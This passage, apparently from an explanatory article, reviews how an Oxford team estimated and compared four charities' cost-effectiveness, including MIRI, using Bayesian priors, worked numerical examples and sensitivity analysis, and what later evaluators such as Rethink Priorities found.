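The model also assumed that the evaluator picks better charities than donors would find on their own. Giving What We Can later examined this in its "Evaluating the Evaluators" project, which checks whether donors can rely on the organisations that advise them.

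In its reply to the 2023 review, Animal Charity Evaluators said it would develop a new decision-making process for its Recommended Charity Fund, which distributes donations among the charities it recommends. The process was meant to take better account of what additional money would achieve at each charity, a figure the Oxford model also needed.

Animal Charity Evaluators was less willing to commit to cost-effectiveness estimates for Movement Grants, its programme of smaller grants to animal groups. Many applicants work where the movement is small or with species that few people have tried to help. Animal Charity Evaluators said it could not investigate each application well enough to make a meaningful estimate, so it relied on signs such as whether the applicant's plan made sense and how much priority the animals deserved.

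In 2024, Giving What We Can examined both programmes again. It decided not to defer to the charity recommendations, which disappointed Animal Charity Evaluators. But it recognised Movement Grants as an effective place to give, alongside the EA Animal Welfare Fund. Animal Charity Evaluators had changed Movement Grants after the 2023 review, and the new grants met Giving What We Can's standard for the cost-effectiveness of additional money.

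The Oxford model estimated the value of Animal Charity Evaluators' recommendations, which Giving What We Can would not rely on seven years later. That does not show the recommendations were poor in 2017, when the charities and the method were different. But a model that multiplies money moved by the quality of the advice needs evidence for both, and evidence of the money moved is much easier to find.

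## How the four estimates were compared and the grant decided

All four models gave their results in HEWALYs, the team's common unit. Before comparing the charities, the team combined each one's estimate with its prior for how much good a charity is likely to do. 80,000 Hours then came first, with an average of 1,038 HEWALYs per $10,000. If the team had given its £10,000 to the charity with the highest average before this adjustment, MIRI would almost certainly have received it. In the discussion of the Project's post *Expected value estimates we cautiously took literally*, the team put the average from MIRI's model at 2,053,690,000 HEWALYs per $10,000, or about 200,000 years of healthy human life for every dollar. The adjustment cut that average to 180.8, about an eleven-millionth of the original figure.

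### Why the team adjusted its estimates

The method goes back to an argument that GiveWell published in 2011. If a bathroom scale shows that a cat weighs 400 kilograms, the owner concludes that the scale is broken, because cats never weigh that much and scales do break. GiveWell thought donors should be just as suspicious of a rough calculation that shows an enormous impact. In its framework, a donor combines the estimate with a prediction of the donation's value based on other evidence and experience. The more room for error the estimate has, the closer the donor should stay to the prediction.

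In *Expected value estimates you can take (somewhat) literally*, Thrasymachus (2014) then proposed a geometric way to work out how far an estimate should fall back towards the average, and thought the result supported GiveWell's attitude. The title of the Oxford team's post alludes to this debate.

GiveWell itself came to rely mostly on a different safeguard. It makes sceptical adjustments to the key inputs of its models, so it doesn't take an effect size from a study's abstract at face value. Readers can then see which inputs GiveWell distrusts and by how much. The Oxford team made one adjustment at the end, which doesn't show whether or where MIRI's model went wrong. But the team could apply it without knowing which of MIRI's speculative inputs to correct.

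### Combining an estimate with a prior

A derivation published by GiveWell treats a model's estimate as the charity's true effectiveness multiplied by an error. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If the prior and the error are both log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the combined estimate is a weighted average:

combined estimate = (prior mean ÷ prior variance + model's estimate ÷ model's variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ model's variance)

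The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a vague estimate has a large variance and gets little weight.

This invented example uses a base-10 logarithmic scale, where each step of 1 means ten times as much good. The prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the typical charity does 1 unit of good per pound, and about two thirds of charities do between 0.1 and 10. The model of charity A gives an estimate of 2 (100 units) with a standard deviation of 0.5. The model of charity B gives an estimate of 5 (100,000 units) with a standard deviation of 3.

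A's variance is 0.25, so its estimate has a weight of 4 against the prior's weight of 1. The combined estimate is (0 × 1 + 2 × 4) ÷ 5 = 1.6. B's variance is 9, so its estimate has a weight of 1/9. The combined estimate is (0 × 1 + 5 × 1/9) ÷ (1 + 1/9) = 0.5. The table converts these results back into units of good per pound.

| Units of good per pound (invented) | Charity A | Charity B |
|---|---|---|
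| Median before the prior | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average before the prior | about 190 | about 2 quadrillion |
| Median after the prior | about 40 | about 3 |
| Average after the prior | about 68 | about 34 |

B's average starts trillions of times higher than A's but ends at half of A's. A's estimate barely changes because its model has a much smaller margin of error.

Better evidence could put B ahead of A. GiveWell used its framework to show the value of examining a charity from several angles, and the same formula shows why this helps. Nine independent estimates of B, each giving 5 with a standard deviation of 3, would together have a standard deviation of 1. B's evidence would then count as much as the prior, its median would rise from 3 to about 316, and it would easily beat A. The nine estimates have to be independent, though, because estimates that all rest on the same guess about the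 future count for little more than one.

### The ranking and the grant

The inputs that the team settled in its six-hour session produced this order after the prior:

1. 80,000 Hours
2. MIRI
3. Animal Charity Evaluators
4. StrongMinds

A team member later said that the four estimates differed by two orders of magnitude. The estimate for 80,000 Hours, the winner, was 1,038 HEWALYs per $10,000, or about $10 per HEWALY. That implies somewhere around 10 HEWALYs per $10,000 for StrongMinds, or roughly $1,000 per HEWALY.

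The team followed the ranking and gave the £10,000 to 80,000 Hours. Each member had also pledged a secret amount of their own money, between £0 and £200, to whichever charity won. At most ten people came to hear the decision.

The members' agreement on the result is weaker evidence than it might look, because Lagerros and Sittler found that members deferred too much to people they saw as authorities, including to Sittler's current ranking of the candidates. Beforehand, the two had worried that members would defend their favourite charities too stubbornly.

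### How much depended on the prior

The team knew that the ranking of the top two depended on the width of its prior. If it had set the prior's scale parameter, which controls that width, above about 1.09, MIRI would have ranked above 80,000 Hours.

The invented example shows how this happens. Only the prior's standard deviation changes in the table below.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Average for A | Average for B |
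|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 68 | 34 |
| 1.5 | 115 | about 1,200 |
| 2 | 142 | about 53,000 |

B's average overtakes A's when the prior's standard deviation reaches about 1.13. The similarity to the team's 1.09 is a coincidence. Even at a standard deviation of 2, A's median is higher, at about 76 compared with about 35 for B. B can still have the higher average because there is a small chance that it is extremely good, and a wider prior gives that chance more weight.

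The team needed a good reason for the width of its prior, but one member thought nobody had found a principled way to choose the variance. The member did think it reasonable to base the median on GiveDirectly's cash transfers. For the variance, the member considered a discussion by Michael Dickens the best attempt so far. A reader of Dickens's *On Priors* (2016) suggested that he run his analysis with every reasonable prior. Dickens had already tried two shapes, a log-normal distribution and a Pareto distribution, which allows for more extreme values.

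The Oxford team invited anyone who disagreed with its parameters to try others. It also raised the possibility of learning the right prior by checking which one would have best predicted impact in earlier years. That could work for a charity like StrongMinds, where researchers can follow up patients. A reader doubted that it would work for MIRI, because even ten years later people might know what MIRI had published but not whether it had drawn money away from more fruitful research, or how good or bad the far future would be.

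### Does the prior assume away the case for MIRI?

Another reader found the result hard to accept. The reader thought that a donor who had found an excellent charity, such as the Against Malaria Foundation, and then heard for the first time that preventing extinction could protect an astronomical number of future lives should strongly suspect that they had been looking in the wrong area. With the team's prior, the donor could carry on almost as before.

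The reader had identified a real problem. Under the log-normal prior in the invented example, the chance of a charity being 100,000 times as good as the typical one is about one in 3.5 million, and the chance of it being a billion times as good is about one in ten quintillion. No model built from informed guesses could overcome odds like that. A prior centred on cash transfers may be sensible for charities that help people alive today, but the dispute is about whether the same distribution covers attempts to prevent extinction.

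Critics had raised a similar objection to GiveWell's original argument, which GiveWell had illustrated with a normal distribution. Vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones, and a normal distribution makes such a gap almost impossible. GiveWell replied that the argument worked just as well with a log-normal distribution. That answers the objection about vaccines, since a factor of a few hundred is unusual but believable on a log-normal prior. The reply is much less effective in MIRI's case, because MIRI's claimed advantage was vastly larger.

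Dropping the prior would still be worse, because any organisation could then win the grant if its model assumed a large enough value for the future. It would have been better to give some probability to a wider prior and report how the ranking changed.

### The size of the future

MIRI's enormous average came largely from one input, a far future of about 10^17 person-years, equivalent to a population of ten billion lasting ten million years. A reader saw no justification for the 10^17 figure and asked what would happen if it were 10^11 or 10^50. If each person-year counts as one HEWALY, the average implies that $10,000 lowers the chance of losing that future by about two in 100 million. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano supplied some of the model's other inputs.

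Before the prior is applied, replacing 10^17 with 10^11 would divide MIRI's average by a million, leaving about 2,000 HEWALYs per $10,000. The prior reduces the effect of such changes but doesn't eliminate it. In the invented example, dividing B's estimate by a million lowers its average after the prior by a factor of only four, from 34 to about 9. Raising the estimate by 33 orders of magnitude, as in going from 10^17 to 10^50, increases that average to nearly 70,000, and B wins easily. Both calculations leave the spread of B's estimate unchanged, but someone who seriously thought that 10^11 and 10^50 were both possible would have to widen it too.

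The reader recommended a sensitivity analysis to find the inputs that matter most, and then breaking any dominant one into parts that are easier to estimate. To break down the value of the future this way, a modeller multiplies, for each future period, the chance that humanity survives until then by the number of beings alive and by how good their lives are, and then adds up the periods. People who disagree about the figure of 10^17 can then say whether they disagree about survival, population or quality of life.

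### Was 80,000 Hours really safer?

The estimate for 80,000 Hours, which ranked first, also had weaknesses. Its author expected 80,000 Hours to stay ahead of MIRI because of safer donations to global health, even though many of the career changes led to riskier work.

That works only if the safe part is large enough. MIRI's estimate of 180.8 HEWALYs per $10,000 is about 17% of 80,000 Hours' 1,038. If actual pledgers' share of the 80,000 Hours estimate matches their 13% share of the impact-adjusted plan changes, they contribute about 135, which is less than MIRI's figure. This rough calculation unfairly values everyone else at zero, but much of what it leaves out is speculative work like MIRI's, and the prior would heavily reduce the value of that work.

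A wider spread alone could also have changed the order. If charity A in the invented example had a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 0.5, its average after the prior would drop from 68 to 26, below B's 34. The method therefore favors any model that leaves out a source of uncertainty. By treating varied careers as similar pledges, the team made 80,000 Hours look more predictable than it was, so the prior lowered its estimate less.

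MIRI could plausibly have come first if the team had made different but equally defensible choices. Whether StrongMinds or Animal Charity Evaluators could have is less clear. StrongMinds needed a hundredfold improvement, and no plausible change to the cost or duration of therapy would have been enough. For Animal Charity Evaluators, placing a higher value on a year of an animal's life could have made up a large gap.

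### What the team thought of its own work

The team member who was unhappy with the choice of variance thought the adjusted estimates were useful as rough guides but that nobody should take them literally. The rest of the team chose to base the grant on them anyway. This member would rather have spent the time gathering qualitative information, such as details about an organisation that do not fit into a calculation. Building the MIRI model had helped the member realise how important AI safety was, but the member would not rely on such a model when deciding whether to donate to MIRI.

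A reader who also built models was unsure whether they led to better decisions than qualitative analysis, and wondered how anyone could find out. The reader was still glad to see more serious models, because so few people used them. That is a reasonable argument for doing the exercise once, but not for letting its result decide who gets the grant.

Lagerros and Sittler called the models "extremely speculative" and "a moderately useful contribution", and believed few people had read them. They guessed that between a quarter and three quarters of the Project's value came from what the two of them learned about leading a team and about their own strengths. Sittler suspected, with low confidence, that not starting the Project would have been slightly better, because he would have been happier, had more time for his studies, and probably written about priorities on his own. He thought building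 models informally with two or three close friends would have worked better.

A commenter on their review wrote that spending 800 hours to allocate £10,000 seemed "somewhat crazy", because the leaders could have done paid work for those hours and given their wages, along with the £10,000, to almost any effective charity. The commenter first claimed that 800 hours at the minimum wage would earn more than £10,000, then corrected this to about £6,000. A team member agreed that the grant was too small for the work, and added that the 800 hours covered only the two leaders. But the member disagreed that almost any effective charity would do, because the team's estimates varied a hundredfold.

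If that spread is real, the member is right, and giving £16,000 to StrongMinds would do about 1.6% as much good as giving £10,000 to 80,000 Hours. But the research improved the grant only if the team would otherwise have chosen a worse charity, and the spread came from the same speculative models. The leaders thought a grant of £1,000 to £2,000 would have brought nearly all the same benefits. They recommended that anyone repeating the Project do it in a month, or in a week of full-time work, since building the models and choosing their inputs had taken about that long.

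### Later attempts to compare causes

Rethink Priorities took up the same problem in 2023 with far more resources. It ran its cross-cause model with 150,000 independent samples of each parameter and let users change the distributions to see how the results changed. More samples make the calculation more precise, but they don't correct poor guesses about the inputs.

Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* examined the kind of assumption behind the Oxford team's 10^17. It found that reducing existential risk has astronomical value only under a few assumptions. One of these is that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which the risk of extinction is high now but will later become very low.

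If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, removing all of this century's risk adds an average of only one century to humanity's future, because the risk returns in the next. If the risk is 20% this century but 0.01% in each later century, removing this century's risk adds an average of 2,000 centuries. With a steady population of ten billion, a future of 10^17 person-years requires an even lower later risk, about 0.001% per century. The Oxford figure therefore depends on humanity becoming extremely safe or its population growing enormously.

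Rethink Priorities also warned that estimates from very different kinds of model are difficult to compare, and this applies to the Oxford ranking. The spread in a model of therapy can come from trials, while the spread in a model of MIRI comes from people's guesses about how wrong they might be. The formula for combining an estimate with a prior treats both spreads as equivalent.

Who makes the guesses can also be controversial. When Rethink Priorities announced its Cross Cause Fund, a commenter objected that half of the research team had been strong advocates for animal welfare and that none seemed to have a special interest in global health. The organisation's chief executive disputed this and said that counting backgrounds was a crude guide to bias at best. GiveWell, for instance, might employ many people who have worked on malaria because malaria charities do well in its research. The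 worry applied more to the Oxford team, because its few remaining members decided the inputs among themselves.

Rethink Priorities also found in its cross-cause work that the method used to combine different views into one decision (the aggregation method) changes the answer. Suppose a team of five is choosing between the invented charities A and B, and three members favour a prior with a standard deviation of 1 while two favour a standard deviation of 2. If they vote, A wins by three to two. If they average their estimates instead, B wins with more than 21,000 to A's 97 or so, because the two people with the wider prior think B is so much better. They could also divide £10,000 in proportion to the votes, which would give A £6,000 and B £4,000.
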